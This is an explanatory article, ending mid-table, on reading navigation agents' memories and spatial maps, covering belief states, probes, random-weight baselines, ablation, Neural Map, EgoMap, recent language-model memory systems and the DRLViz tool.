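# Reading an agent's internal map to trace what it perceived, remembered and acted on

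## What an internal map is and how it can be read

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in an observation and chooses an action at each time step. Robot vacuum cleaners and programs that play video games are both agents. An agent's internal map is any information it stores, as numbers, about the layout of its surroundings, such as where the walls are, which corridors lead back to the start, and where an object was when last in view. Some agents are designed with a grid for this purpose, while others have only a general-purpose memory in which something map-like forms during training.

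Researchers have looked for such maps in agents that play Doom, simulated robots that move through houses, a program that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and language models. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. It is useful in practice because an observer who can read a robot's map can tell whether the robot chose badly or chose sensibly based on a wrong picture of the building, two failures that can look the same from outside.

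### Why an agent needs a memory

An environment is partially observable when an agent's current observation shows only part of it. A robot in a building with one camera view is in this situation, unlike a chess program, which has access to the whole board. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe a robot in a large office building whose wheels sometimes overshoot and whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. If the robot picks each action from its latest observation alone, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same, which they call "hardly a promising approach". Some randomness helps a little, because a robot with fixed responses can loop forever. To act really well, the robot has to remember past actions and observations and use them to tell apart places that look alike.

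Their ideal form of memory is the belief state, a list of probabilities with one entry for each state the world might be in. Their small example has four squares in a row, which look identical except for the third, the goal. The robot starts on square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It then tries to move east. The move works nine times in ten and otherwise sends the robot west, and a move blocked by either end of the row leaves it where it was. The robot does not see the goal after this move, so its belief becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second move east, again with no goal in sight, it is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The east end is now the most likely position by far, although the latest observation alone could not distinguish it from squares 1 and 2.

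The update rule behind these numbers is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o after arriving there, and the division makes the new beliefs add up to one. For square 4 after the first move, 0.9 × 0.333 gives 0.300. The values for the three blank squares add up to 0.667, so the new belief is 0.300 / 0.667 = 0.450. A belief state that follows this rule contains all the information from the robot's past that is relevant to where it is now.

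Neural network agents rarely come with such a rule. Their memory state is the set of numbers they carry from one time step to the next. In a recurrent network such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), the new memory state is a fixed function of the old one and the current observation. Training determines what that function preserves, and nobody labels the numbers. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) showed that this memory matters: when they restricted their simulated robots to the latest observation, the robots almost never reached their goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead gave a language model the entire grid at every move, partly to keep memory from complicating the experiment.

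### Kinds of map

In an invented example, a robot stands at a crossing at step 5, facing north, and sees a key three cells ahead. At step 6 it turns right and heads east, looking into side rooms as it goes. At step 60 it reaches a locked door twelve cells east of the crossing, and heads back towards the key.

If the designers built a map into this robot, its memory consists of cells, each assigned to a place in the building. *Semantic Mapping in Indoor Embodied AI* (Raychaudhuri and Chang, 2025) describes the usual form, a top-down grid in which each cell stands for a patch of floor. The simplest version is the occupancy grid, which marks each cell as free or blocked. It would help the robot find its way back to the crossing, but it doesn't record where the keys are. Richer maps store object categories, or lists of numbers that a trained vision network produces from the camera image. When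 a cell holds such a list, a reader can tell which place the cell stands for but may not know what the numbers mean.

An implicit map is spatial information in a memory that nobody designed as a map. The LSTM of the blind robots is an example, because no part of it was designed to correspond to any part of a house. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) makes much the same distinction between explicit and implicit memory. Raychaudhuri and Chang, however, use "implicit" differently, for learned numbers inside the cells of a built-in map.

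An egocentric map places things relative to the agent's own position and heading, while an allocentric map places them relative to a fixed frame, such as the building. The key's allocentric position, counted in cells east and north from the crossing, is (0, 3) throughout. Its egocentric position is three cells ahead at step 5, three cells to the left once the robot has turned, and twelve cells behind and three to the left at the locked door. An egocentric memory therefore has to update the key's entry at every move. An allocentric memory can leave the entry unchanged, but the robot must then keep track of its own position.

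Designers of built-in maps must also choose how to combine new observations with old ones. Raychaudhuri and Chang list overwriting, taking the maximum or the average, and a learned update rule. This choice determines which errors the map makes. Taking the maximum keeps the mark for the key after somebody has picked the key up, while overwriting erases it the first time the camera covers that cell and fails to detect the key, even if the key is still there.

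Many papers call such representations "cognitive maps". The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term in 1948, in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*, to describe a general picture of a maze that rats seemed to learn in addition to any fixed sequence of turns. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman was continuing a quarrel among behaviourists, who explained behaviour through stimulus and response, although readers often treat his article as a break with behaviourism.

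### Registered, stored, used

The robot turned back at step 60. Explaining this by saying that it remembered the key involves three separate claims. The first is that the robot registered the key at step 5, meaning that seeing it changed the memory state. The second is that the memory still stored the key's location at step 59. The third is that the robot used this stored location, meaning that it caused the turn.

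Any of these can fail while the behaviour stays the same. A robot that turns back at every locked door would have done so here even if it had never seen a key. Another might store the key's location correctly but still turn back out of the same habit. Step 59 is the right time to read the memory state because the door has not yet come into view, and any information from step 5 that affects the decision at step 60 must be stored there.

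Registration is the easiest to check, and one does so by viewing the memory directly. With a built-in map, one compares cell (0, 3) before and after step 5. With an ordinary memory, one plots the numbers over time and looks for a jump. A jump alone is weak evidence, since the robot may have reacted to a patch of yellow or to its own halt at the crossing. A better test is to run the robot twice, with the same actions, in two buildings that differ only in the key. If the memory states after step 5 are identical, the robot did not register the key and there is nothing further to trace. If they differ, something about the key affected the memory, though the comparison does not show what.

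Direct viewing is more likely to produce false findings when there are many numbers to view. The robots in Wijmans and colleagues' study each carry 3,072. If we test every number for a link with the key, and accept any link that chance would produce one time in twenty, about 154 numbers will pass even if none has anything to do with keys. Neuroscientists made this point in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from that experiment and collects similar false findings from neural networks.

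### Training a probe

To find out what the memory stored, researchers usually train a probe, a separate model that predicts a fact about the environment from the agent's memory or activations (the numbers passing through its network). For the key, they would run the robot through several hundred buildings, with the key in a different place each time, and save the memory state at step 59 of each run together with the key's true position. They would then train the probe to predict the position from the memory state, adjusting the probe's weights but not the robot's.

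The test must use buildings that the probe was not trained on. With only twenty buildings, a probe could learn to identify each one from some quirk of the memory state and output where the key was in that building, even if the memory state held no record of the key. Wijmans and colleagues tested in houses that were new to both the robot and the probe, so any information about a particular house had to come from the robot's one walk through it. The key's position must also vary independently of the route. If robots always pause at the crossing nearest the key, a probe could locate the key from a memory of the pause alone.

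A probe can answer for one object or for every cell of a grid. In the latter case its answers, laid side by side, form a decoded map, the picture of the environment that a probe produces from the agent's internal numbers. (A language model can also write out a map of its own when asked, which is a different kind of evidence.)

A high score on unseen buildings establishes that the memory state contains enough information for this probe to recover the key's location. A large probe, however, may compute the location from other information in the memory rather than read a location the network has already computed. Even a high score does not show that the robot uses the information. A low score does not establish that the information is missing, because the probe may be too simple for the way the network encodes position, or it may be trained to output allocentric coordinates when the memory holds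 egocentric ones.

### Why an untrained baseline

A good probe score also fails to show that the robot learned to remember anything. Shrink the problem until the memory is a single number. The camera sends +1 when it shows a key on the left, −1 for a key on the right, and 0 when there is no key. Draw two weights at random, say 0.9 and 0.5, and never train them:

new memory = 0.9 × old memory + 0.5 × camera input.

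The memory starts at zero. A key on the left at step 5 makes it +0.5, and a key on the right makes it −0.5. It then shrinks by 10% at each step, reaching about ±0.0017 by step 59, but keeps its sign. A probe that learns "positive means left" will therefore be right every time, even though the network has learned nothing, while guessing would be right half the time.

In a real robot, other observations arrive between step 5 and step 59 and make the trace harder to read, so the score would drop. Suppose the test has 200 unseen buildings, half with the key on the left. Guessing gets 100 right, a probe on a network with random weights gets 156, and a probe on the trained robot gets 162. The probe on the trained robot gets 62 more right than guessing, but only six more than the probe on the random network.

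An untrained baseline therefore applies the same reading method to a network with random weights, to show what training added. One random network may score unusually high or low, so it is better to use several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple test. You probe B copies of the network, each with different random weights, and count how many score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by B + 1. If one of 20 random copies matches the trained robot's 162, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.10, and random weights could still explain the result. If none does, it is 1/21, just under the customary threshold of 0.05.

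Real networks do fail this test. The same paper applied it to BERT, a language model, using probes that predicted whether a film review was favourable. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, recommends the same comparison and notes that other popular reading methods also produce plausible results on untrained networks.

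A memory that fails to beat the baseline may still hold information. In the one-number example, the key's side is still in memory at step 59, and a trained robot might well use such an accidental trace. The baseline only prevents us from crediting the trace to training.

### Ablation and intervention

To find out whether the robot used what it stored, someone has to change the memory and watch what the robot does. Reading the memory alone cannot establish whether its contents affected what the robot did.

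Ablation means switching off part of the memory or network to see whether behaviour changes. If setting the memory state to zero at step 59 stops the robot from turning back at the door, the turn depended on something in memory, though not necessarily the key. Wiping everything also erases the robot's record of its own position, and it may put the network in a state it never met in training, where it behaves oddly for reasons unrelated to what the memory held. Removing a smaller part narrows down the cause, but the behaviour may survive even if that part was in use, because networks often have several pathways that can each produce it. Interpretability researchers call this the hydra effect.

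An intervention is a more specific test, in which an experimenter edits the stored content and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Suppose that at step 59 the experimenter moves the key's recorded place from three cells north of the crossing to three cells south. If the robot uses that record, it should walk back to the crossing and turn south, even though the key is not there. We would not expect that turn from a robot that simply turns round at locked doors, or from one that the edit has merely confused. An edit of the same size with no spatial meaning makes a useful control. Even a successful test leaves some doubt, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases in which an edit produced the expected behaviour by activating a pathway that the network does not normally rely on.

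An experimenter can easily edit a built-in map by copying the contents of one cell into another and clearing the original. In an ordinary memory, the experimenter first has to find which numbers to change and by how much, often by using a probe. The edit can fail even when the probe reads the memory well. Arghal and colleagues could read a rough map from a single layer of their language model, but in preliminary tests their edits changed the model's choice of action only when they altered all the layers at once. A failed edit could therefore mean either that the agent does not use the content or that it uses another copy that the edit did not reach.

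## Neural Map and EgoMap: agents with a map built into their memory

Neural Map (2017) and EgoMap (2020) are early examples of built-in maps. Both are for agents that learn to navigate mazes by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its weights to collect more reward. Both were tested in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom.

When *Neural Map* appeared, most game-playing agents relied on an LSTM or on a store of recent frames. The designer has to set the size of such a store in advance, and much of its content is redundant. Other researchers had already given a Doom agent a map, but they used hand-coded modules to locate the agent, recognise objects and fill in the map. In *Neural Map*, Parisotto and Salakhutdinov (2017) fixed only the layout of the memory, and the agent learned through training what to write into the cells.

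### How Neural Map works

The map is a rectangular grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers called a feature vector. For two-dimensional mazes, the grid had 15 × 15 cells with 32 numbers each, or 7,200 numbers in all. At each time step, the agent condenses its observation into a list of numbers, s, and the simulator supplies its position. The agent then performs four operations.

The global read passes the whole grid through a convolutional network, a type of neural network common in image recognition, which reduces the grid to a summary of 32 numbers, called r.

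The context read searches the grid for particular content. From s and r the agent computes a query, which is also 32 numbers long. It multiplies the query with a cell's vector, number by number, and adds up the products to get that cell's score, which is high when the two lists match. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of cell i = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ).

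If a grid had only three cells, with scores 2, 0 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 1 and 1, and the weights about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The agent receives c, the weighted average of the cells' contents, which here comes mostly from the first cell. Researchers call these weights attention.

The local write computes a new vector for the cell at the agent's position, using s, r, c and the cell's old vector. The update stores the new vector in that cell and leaves every other cell unchanged. The agent then chooses its action from r, c and the new vector.

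A reader can tell from these rules when each entry was made, because a cell changes only while the agent stands in it. But an entry may describe a different place. Since r and c can carry information from anywhere in the grid, the agent could copy the colour of a lamp at the entrance into every cell it later walks through.

An agent that turns on the spot writes to the same cell at every step. In the basic version each write replaces the vector completely, so a sighting from two steps ago survives only if the write network copies it into each new vector. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov also built a version with gates borrowed from the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM. For each number in the vector, a gate z between 0 and 1 sets how much of the new value to let in:

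(1 − z) × old value + z × new value.

This version learned much faster than the basic one, and its training was more stable.

### What the maze scores show

In the main test, Goal-Search, the agent starts near a coloured indicator tile. A blue indicator means the teal goal is correct, and a green indicator means the red goal is. Both goals are placed randomly in the maze. The agent sees only a strip three squares wide and fifteen long, up to the nearest walls, so it has to remember the indicator's colour until it finds a goal.

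On 1,000 mazes outside the training set, the basic Neural Map reached the correct goal 91.7% of the time and the gated version 96.4%. An LSTM agent reached it 57.4% of the time, an agent that stored its last 32 observations 83.4%, and an agent that moved at random 38.8%.

The LSTM did much better in the version of the paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2018. Stöckel (2018) reproduces that version's tables in a set of lecture slides also titled *Neural Map*. Neural Map's two scores are unchanged, but the LSTM solves 91.4% of the mazes. This cut the gated map's lead from 39 points to five, and the map without gates did no better than the LSTM. The gap was wider in the largest mazes, where the gated map solved 94.0% and the LSTM 83.4%. The grid therefore helps, but an agent with an ordinary memory can also remember the indicator's colour in most of these mazes.

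The same tables include a smaller grid of 8 × 8 cells, which scored 97.3%. In the largest mazes, each cell covers three or four squares, so a reader could not tell from the cell's position which square an entry came from.

In Doom, the indicator was a torch and the goals were towers. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov trained their agent in a single maze and tested it in six others, where it found the right tower in 66.6% of episodes, compared with 52.4% for an LSTM alone. The agent needed an LSTM as well as the map because several positions in the game shared one cell of its 9 × 9 grid. An agent with only the map would often stop at a wall and start to turn, but by the next frame it had no record of which way it was turning, so it swung left and right without getting anywhere. The LSTM solved this by keeping track of recent actions. That part of the agent's memory is outside the map, so a reader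 who views only the grid will miss it.

### Reading the map through attention

To see what the agent had learned, Parisotto and Salakhutdinov ran it through an example maze with a blue indicator and plotted its attention weights as an image, with higher weights shown brighter. When the agent came upon the red goal, which was the wrong one, a faint spot appeared at the place from which it had earlier seen the indicator. When it first saw the teal goal, the same spot became bright. They concluded that the agent used the context read to keep track of the indicator.

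This interpretation is sensible because the agent needs the indicator's colour exactly when a goal comes into view. But an attention picture shows only which cells contributed to the average, not what they contributed or whether this decided the next move. The agent also receives the summary r, which could have carried the colour by itself.

Brightness is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the size of the grid. In a grid of 225 cells, a cell that scores 2 while all the others score 0 gets a weight of 0.03, compared with 0.79 in the three-cell example. A score of 6 would give it 0.64. The same cell, with unchanged content, can therefore look faint under one query and bright under another that matches it better.

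### How EgoMap fills its grid

*EgoMap* (Beeching, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) kept the grid and both reads but changed how the agent writes. The agent receives a depth image along with the colour image, and a convolutional network reduces the two to 40 feature vectors of 16 numbers each. Each vector describes one patch of the picture. The patch's position in the picture gives its direction, and the depth image gives its distance. For instance, something three metres away and 30 degrees to the right is 2.6 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the right. The agent ignores height and assigns the vector to the cell for that piece of floor, averaging any vectors that fall in the same cell.

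An egocentric grid has to shift every time the agent moves, and turns are the hardest moves to handle. When the agent turns by a few degrees, most of the old cells land between cells of the new grid, so the program has to mix neighbouring values. When Beeching and colleagues tried this on artificial maps, the contents had visibly smeared by step 100 and almost vanished by step 180, while some of their tasks lasted up to 500 steps. Despite its name, EgoMap therefore stores its map in a fixed, allocentric frame and rotates only a copy into the agent's egocentric frame for each read.

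What happens next depends on what the cell already holds. If it was empty, the new features go in unchanged. If it has content and nothing new falls on it, the old content stays in full. If it has both, the two are blended:

new content = 0.9 × old content + 0.1 × new features.

Beeching and colleagues also extended the context read so that the agent can sharpen its attention by multiplying all the scores by a factor of one or more, called the temperature, before the softmax. With a factor of 3, the scores 2, 0 and 0 become 6, 0 and 0, and the first weight rises from 0.79 to above 0.99.

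The agent also receives the average position of the cells it attended to, weighted the same way, so it learns where the content lies. This average misleads when attention is split. If two equally good matches lie at the far left and the far right, their average position is straight ahead, where there may be nothing.

### One object, two entries

For someone reading the map, the main difference between the designs is that Neural Map records a sighting in the cell where the agent stands, while EgoMap records it in the cell where the object is. Suppose the robot from the earlier example stands at the crossing, cell (0, 0), and sees the key three cells to the north. Later it enters a side room at (2, 3) and sees the same key two cells to the west. Neural Map writes the first sighting into (0, 0) and the second into (2, 3), so the grid holds two records of one key, and neither is in cell (0, 3),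 where the key lies. EgoMap writes both sightings into (0, 3).

The entry at the crossing in Neural Map's grid means something like "a key is visible from here", so it is correct even though it doesn't match the key's location on a floor plan. For the same reason, two different objects seen from one spot share a cell, and a room that the agent has looked into but never entered stays blank. The bright spot in the Goal-Search picture likewise marks where the agent was when it saw the indicator.

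Beeching and colleagues give this difference as one reason their agent does better. The other is that Neural Map distinguishes only four headings, while EgoMap works with any angle.

### How long old content lasts

EgoMap's blending rule steadies the map against flicker in the network's output, but it also makes the map slow to change. If someone replaces the key with a lamp in the same cell, the first new sighting leaves the cell 90% key and 10% lamp. The lamp accounts for more than half only after seven sightings. After ten, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the old content remains.

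This fading happens only when the agent sees the cell again. While the camera points elsewhere, the cell keeps the key's features at full strength, even for hundreds of steps. If somebody instead moves the key to an empty cell, the new cell stores the key's features in full at the first sighting, while the old cell still holds its earlier content. EgoMap then also has two entries for one object, this time because the object moved rather than the agent. Beeching and colleagues list moving objects as future work.

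### EgoMap's scores and ablations

Beeching and colleagues compared EgoMap with Neural Map and with an ordinary recurrent agent that had no map. In Find and Return, the agent starts beside a green totem and must find a red one, then go back. The task is their version of Minotaur, from the later Neural Map paper. According to the tables in Stöckel's slides, Neural Map completed 99.7% of Minotaur episodes in the smallest mazes, compared with 90.0% for an LSTM, but the two were almost level in the largest mazes, at 30.2% and 29.4%.

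In two further tasks the agent collects four or six items in a fixed order, and in Labyrinth it looks for the exit. The agent loses a little reward with every step. The table gives average rewards in 64 layouts that the agents had not seen in training, over three training runs.

| Task | No map | Neural Map | EgoMap | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and Return | 0.633 | 0.723 | 0.848 | 1.0 |
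| Six items | 2.545 | 2.465 | 2.801 | 3.5 |
| Four items | 2.266 | 2.223 | 2.291 | 2.5 |
| Labyrinth | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.732 | 1.0 |

EgoMap's lead is largest in Find and Return, where the agent always has to go back to a place it has left. Neural Map does slightly worse than the agent without a map in the two item tasks. The agent without a map also received exact data about its own motion, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect.

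An ablation study on Find and Return shows which parts of EgoMap matter. At that stage of training, the full agent scored 0.814, the agent without a map 0.662, the agent without the global read 0.771, and the agent without the attention read 0.811. The 0.003 difference between the full agent and the one without the attention read is far smaller than the variation between training runs. Beeching and colleagues write that both reads bring large improvements over having no map, which is true of each read on its own, but adding attention to an agent that already has the global read makes no measurable difference to its score on this task.

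The result for temperature points the same way. EgoMap's scores are cosine similarities, which always lie between −1 and 1. With a temperature of one and 576 cells, no cell can receive more than about 1.3% of the attention, so an attention picture would be almost uniformly grey. Yet the agent without an adjustable temperature scored 0.815. (Removing the position information also left the score at 0.814, and a different similarity measure raised it to 0.828.)

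These variants appear to be agents trained separately without the part in question, since one of them uses a different similarity measure throughout. An agent trained with both reads may still come to depend on its attention. The ablations do show that an agent can learn Find and Return about equally well without attention, even though pictures of that attention are supposed to explain how the agent does these tasks.

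### Is EgoMap "highly interpretable"?

Beeching and colleagues call their design "highly interpretable" and support this with key moments from two episodes. In the six-item episode, the agent sees a blue sphere at step 5. The sphere is item 4 in the order, so the agent cannot collect it yet, but the sphere's features enter the map. The agent collects item 3 between steps 105 and 108, and its attention immediately settles on the place where the map holds the sphere. By step 140 the sphere is in view, and the agent no longer queries the map for it. In the Find and Return episode, once the agent has found the red totem, its attention goes to the green totem where it started.

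The timing is the best part of this evidence, because the agent starts attending to the sphere's cell when the sphere becomes its next target. If the cell drew attention merely because its content was unusual, it should have done so all along. About 100 steps pass between sighting and query, so the information must have lasted that long.

To show what the cells contained, Beeching and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. This reduced the 16 numbers in each cell to three, which can be drawn as the red, green and blue of a picture. Patches in the picture show that some cells differ from others, but they may not reveal what the agent relies on. Suppose wall brightness changes the numbers by up to 1, and an item's place in the order changes them by up to 0.1. The picture will then mostly show wall brightness, even if the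 agent uses only the order.

An untrained EgoMap would probably produce similar patches in the right places. The depth image determines which cell each vector goes to, regardless of the network's weights, and even random weights turn a blue sphere and a grey wall into different numbers. We therefore cannot attribute the objects' correct positions to training. Random weights are much less likely to produce attention that moves to the next item at the right moment, but a comparison with an untrained network would have to confirm that.

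EgoMap makes it easy to see where the agent recorded something, which an LSTM does not. The pictures also give good reason to think that the agent registered the sphere and stored it. It is less certain that the agent used that record to find the sphere, because the evidence comes from chosen episodes rather than a count of how often attention falls on the next item. Nobody edited the stored content to see whether the agent would walk to the wrong place, and the ablations cover only Find and Return, not the six-item task.

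### Positions supplied by the simulator

Neither agent had to work out where it was. Neural Map received the agent's exact position from the simulator, which Parisotto and Salakhutdinov call a major disadvantage. They also describe an egocentric version that always writes to the centre of the grid and shifts everything else as the agent moves, so it needs only the agent's velocity. EgoMap received exact depth and exact motion.

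A real robot has to estimate its own movement, and its errors add up. Beeching and colleagues simulated these errors by multiplying each true movement by a random factor close to one. EgoMap kept its advantage with noise of up to about 10%, but with more noise it did only as well as the agent without a map. *MapNet*, by Henriques and Vedaldi, addresses the harder problem of estimating the camera's position and heading while building the map in a grid memory, but they did not use it to control an agent.

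If an observer compares a robot's map with the world and finds an object in the wrong cell, the robot may have misjudged either the object's distance or its own position when it saw the object. EgoMap receives exact depth and motion, so it rarely faces either error, and its neat pictures are weak evidence of how accurate such a map would be on a robot.

### Where agents of 2026 anchor what they saw

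Many recent agents use a language model and keep their memories as written records with coordinates attached. People can read these records without a probe or an attention picture. But the designers still have to choose whether to store the observer's coordinates or the object's, and readers have to know which they chose.

Rasheed and Kabtoul (2026), in *eMEM*, describe a memory for robots in which every observation is stored with a position. After a single sighting of an object, that position is the robot's own. When the robot sees the object again, the program looks for an existing record with a similar name within five metres and merges any match by averaging the two sets of coordinates. Merging removes the duplicate record, but the object's position is still wrong. In the example with the key, taking one cell as one metre, the robot's two positions are (0, 0) and (2, 3), and their average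 is (1, 1.5). The key is at (0, 3), almost two metres away. Rasheed and Kabtoul say the system still needs to be improved by storing coordinates for the object itself.

*Never Look Back* (Chaudhari, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of how much this choice reduces accuracy in practice. Its system, LEDGER, processes video from head-mounted cameras and keeps a record of each object with its estimated position in three dimensions. The paper compares LEDGER with ReMEmbR, an older memory system that answers with the camera wearer's position. When asked where an object was, LEDGER had a median error of 0.99 metres and ReMEmbR 1.49 metres. Always guessing the central point of each clip gave an error of 1.69 metres, so the wearer's position was only slightly better than having no memory.

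LEDGER returned scorable answers to only 153 of the 164 questions, but a variant that answered all of them did about as well, with a median error of 1.00 metre. The two systems also differ in how they detect and describe objects, so the location they store may not explain the whole gap.

A program can also store the right location and then read the wrong one. Kwon and Bang (2026), in *What Spatial Memory Must Store*, work with language-model agents in a world made of blocks, where each memory belongs to the block the agent was looking at. The system was supposed to check whether a remembered object was visible by drawing a line to it from the agent's current position and looking for walls in between. While preparing a live test, Kwon and Bang found that the program drew the line to the observer's old position, or to no position at all, so the check had no effect. Once they corrected this,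 the system classified all 96 objects behind walls as hidden, whereas without a working check it had classified them all as visible. They treat visibility as separate from recall, because the agent should still remember what is in the next room.

Written records need an update rule too. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) describes a memory that overwrites old records. When a book moves from the bed to the desk, its link to the bed disappears at once. One mistaken observation can therefore erase a correct record, as it can when a grid cell is overwritten.

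Chaudhari and colleagues found that small moves and measurement errors are often the same size. Half of the real moves in their kitchen videos were shorter than 0.8 metres, while one position estimate in twenty was off by more than 0.84 metres. When LEDGER counted every shift of over 0.3 metres as a move, it recorded roughly twice as many moves as it should have. They therefore require three sightings in a row at least 0.3 metres from the old position. With this rule, 67.4% of LEDGER's counts were within one of the true number, compared with 57.3% for a simple threshold of 0.8 metres. However, LEDGER misses brief moves, such as when somebody picks up a pan and soon puts it back. EgoMap doesn't decide whether an object has moved, and after three new sightings, 73% of a cell's content is still old.

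Another option is to keep the old record and note when it applied. *BetaMem* (2026) attaches a time period to each state of an object and checks the evidence before changing the shared memory. A reader can then find out what the agent had on record when it acted, which is lost in a map that overwrites or blends its contents. Kwon and Bang point out that walls can change too. An object that was visible when the agent stored it may now be behind a new wall, and their system keeps only the current layout.

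Kwon and Bang also tested whether the way a memory is anchored changes what an agent does, which the pictures of Neural Map and EgoMap do not show. In 24 scenarios, a language model had to decide whether to go ahead with a change to an object, and in 16 of them an earlier note warned against it. Every decision was correct when the system retrieved notes by the object they were about, but 62.5% were correct when it retrieved the same notes by similarity of wording. Most of the errors occurred because the system did not retrieve the warning. When the notes identified the object but had no coordinates, every decision was again correct. The model benefited from having each warning attached to the right object, and the warning's position on the map made no difference.

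## DRLViz and iSEE: reading single memory units in navigation agents

An ordinary recurrent memory is a list of numbers, called units, and a unit's place in the list gives no clue to its meaning. Two studies tried to read such memories unit by unit. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents a program that displays a Doom agent's whole memory over an episode. *What Do Navigation Agents Learn About Their Environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) introduces iSEE (Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts), which trains probes on the memories of household navigation agents and ranks the units that the probes rely on.

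### The Doom task and the memory timeline

The Doom agent has to collect four items in a fixed order: a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue ball (the soul-sphere). The simulator puts the walls, the items and the agent in new places at the start of each episode. Each item collected in the right order adds 0.5 to the agent's reward. Collecting one out of order subtracts 0.25 and kills the agent. Otherwise, the episode ends when the agent has all four items or after 525 steps. Beeching and colleagues later tested EgoMap on closely related tasks.

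Because the agent has only a 90-degree view, it must at least remember which items it has collected, and it would benefit from remembering where it saw the others. In training, a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay, so an item 100 steps away is worth 37% as much as one within reach.

The agent's memory is a GRU with 128 units, each holding a number between −1 and 1. DRLViz draws the memory as a heat map with one row per unit and one column per time step. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange, and values near zero are grey. A full-length episode produces 67,200 cells. Timelines below the heat map show data from the simulator, such as when an item was in view and when the agent collected one. The user can select any stretch of time and replay what the agent saw and did.

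The rows come in arbitrary order, so DRLViz offers five ways to sort them. One uses a projection method called t-SNE to put units with similar activity side by side. The table gives the other four. In the formulas, hᵢ(t) is the value of unit i at step t.

| Criterion | Formula | Units at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Σₜ \|hᵢ(t)\| | Large values, positive or negative |
| Change | Σₜ \|hᵢ(t) − hᵢ(t+1)\| | Values that move a lot |
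| Stable | 1 / change | Values that hardly move |
| Similar | \|average inside an interval − average outside it\| | Values that differ during the interval |

The ranking of units by change depends heavily on the interval chosen. Suppose one unit flips from −0.9 to 0.9 when the agent sees an item and otherwise stays constant, giving it a change score of 1.8. Another unit jitters by only 0.1 at every step, but over 525 steps its score reaches 52.4, so the flipping unit ends up far down the list. Over the ten steps around the flip, the jittering unit scores only 0.9 and the flipping unit ranks first. Sorting by stability also moves the flipping unit up, though units that never change rank even higher.

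Sorting units by activation assumes that large values matter more. Jaunet and colleagues argue that modern training methods make a large value in an unused unit very unlikely. Even if they are right, a small value can matter as much as a large one, because the network multiplies each unit's value by a learned weight when it chooses an action. For example, a value of 0.1 with a weight of 5 has the same effect as a value of 0.5 with a weight of 1.

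### What three experts found

Three researchers who build such agents tried the program for 35 minutes each, using recordings of 20 episodes. One of them, Expert 1, had designed both the agent and the task.

Expert 1 selected the stretch between the third and fourth items and found two units that were blue throughout it and had been grey for most of the episode before. Expert 1 took them for flags, units that record a yes-or-no fact, in this case that the agent had the health pack and should now look for the soul-sphere. But both units became active four steps before the agent collected the health pack, which doesn't quite fit that reading. They may have responded to the sight of the health pack close up, or to the final approach.

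Expert 1 also noticed that the agent chose "right" almost 15 times in a row. The replay showed it in a dead end, turning until it faced the other way. Later it entered the same dead end and escaped the same way. Expert 1 concluded that the memory did not store the dead end. This is plausible, but the agent would also have gone back if it had stored the dead end and failed to use that record.

Expert 2 found a unit that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until it had collected both the red armour and the health pack. In another episode, the agent came across the soul-sphere before it had the red armour. A saliency map, which marks the parts of the picture that most affect the network, did not highlight the sphere, and the heat map showed no visible change. When the agent met the sphere again after collecting the other three items, the saliency map highlighted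 it and the memory changed. Expert 2 concluded that the agent had ignored the sphere until it needed it. EgoMap, by contrast, added a sphere to its map about 100 steps before the agent could collect it, because its write rule stores whatever the camera covers.

The agent's memory may have changed even if no change is visible. If each of the 128 units changed by 0.02, the difference would be too small to see on a colour scale, but a later layer that added the changes with the right signs would receive a total of 2.56. Running the agent twice, once with the sphere in view and once without, would show whether it registered the sphere.

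The experts agreed that the agent deals with one item at a time, and that it stores which items it has collected rather than where it saw the rest. The flags support the first claim, but the evidence for the second is weaker. The experts looked at rows one by one, and a location can be spread over many units without showing up in any single row. Jaunet and colleagues describe such findings as hypotheses to be tested by other means, such as statistics.

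### How the "green armour" unit changed its meaning

Expert 3 began with a unit that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange for the rest of the episode. The unit appeared to record whether the agent had seen the green armour. Expert 3 then checked it in other episodes.

| Situation | Unit | Fits "has seen the green armour"? |
|---|---|---|
| Red armour in view at the start | Blue | Yes, if blue means "not yet" |
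| Green armour comes into view later | Turns orange | Yes |
| No armour in view at the start | Grey | No, it should be blue |
| Green armour in view from the start | Orange | Yes |
| Red armour in view after the agent has collected the green | Stays orange | Yes |

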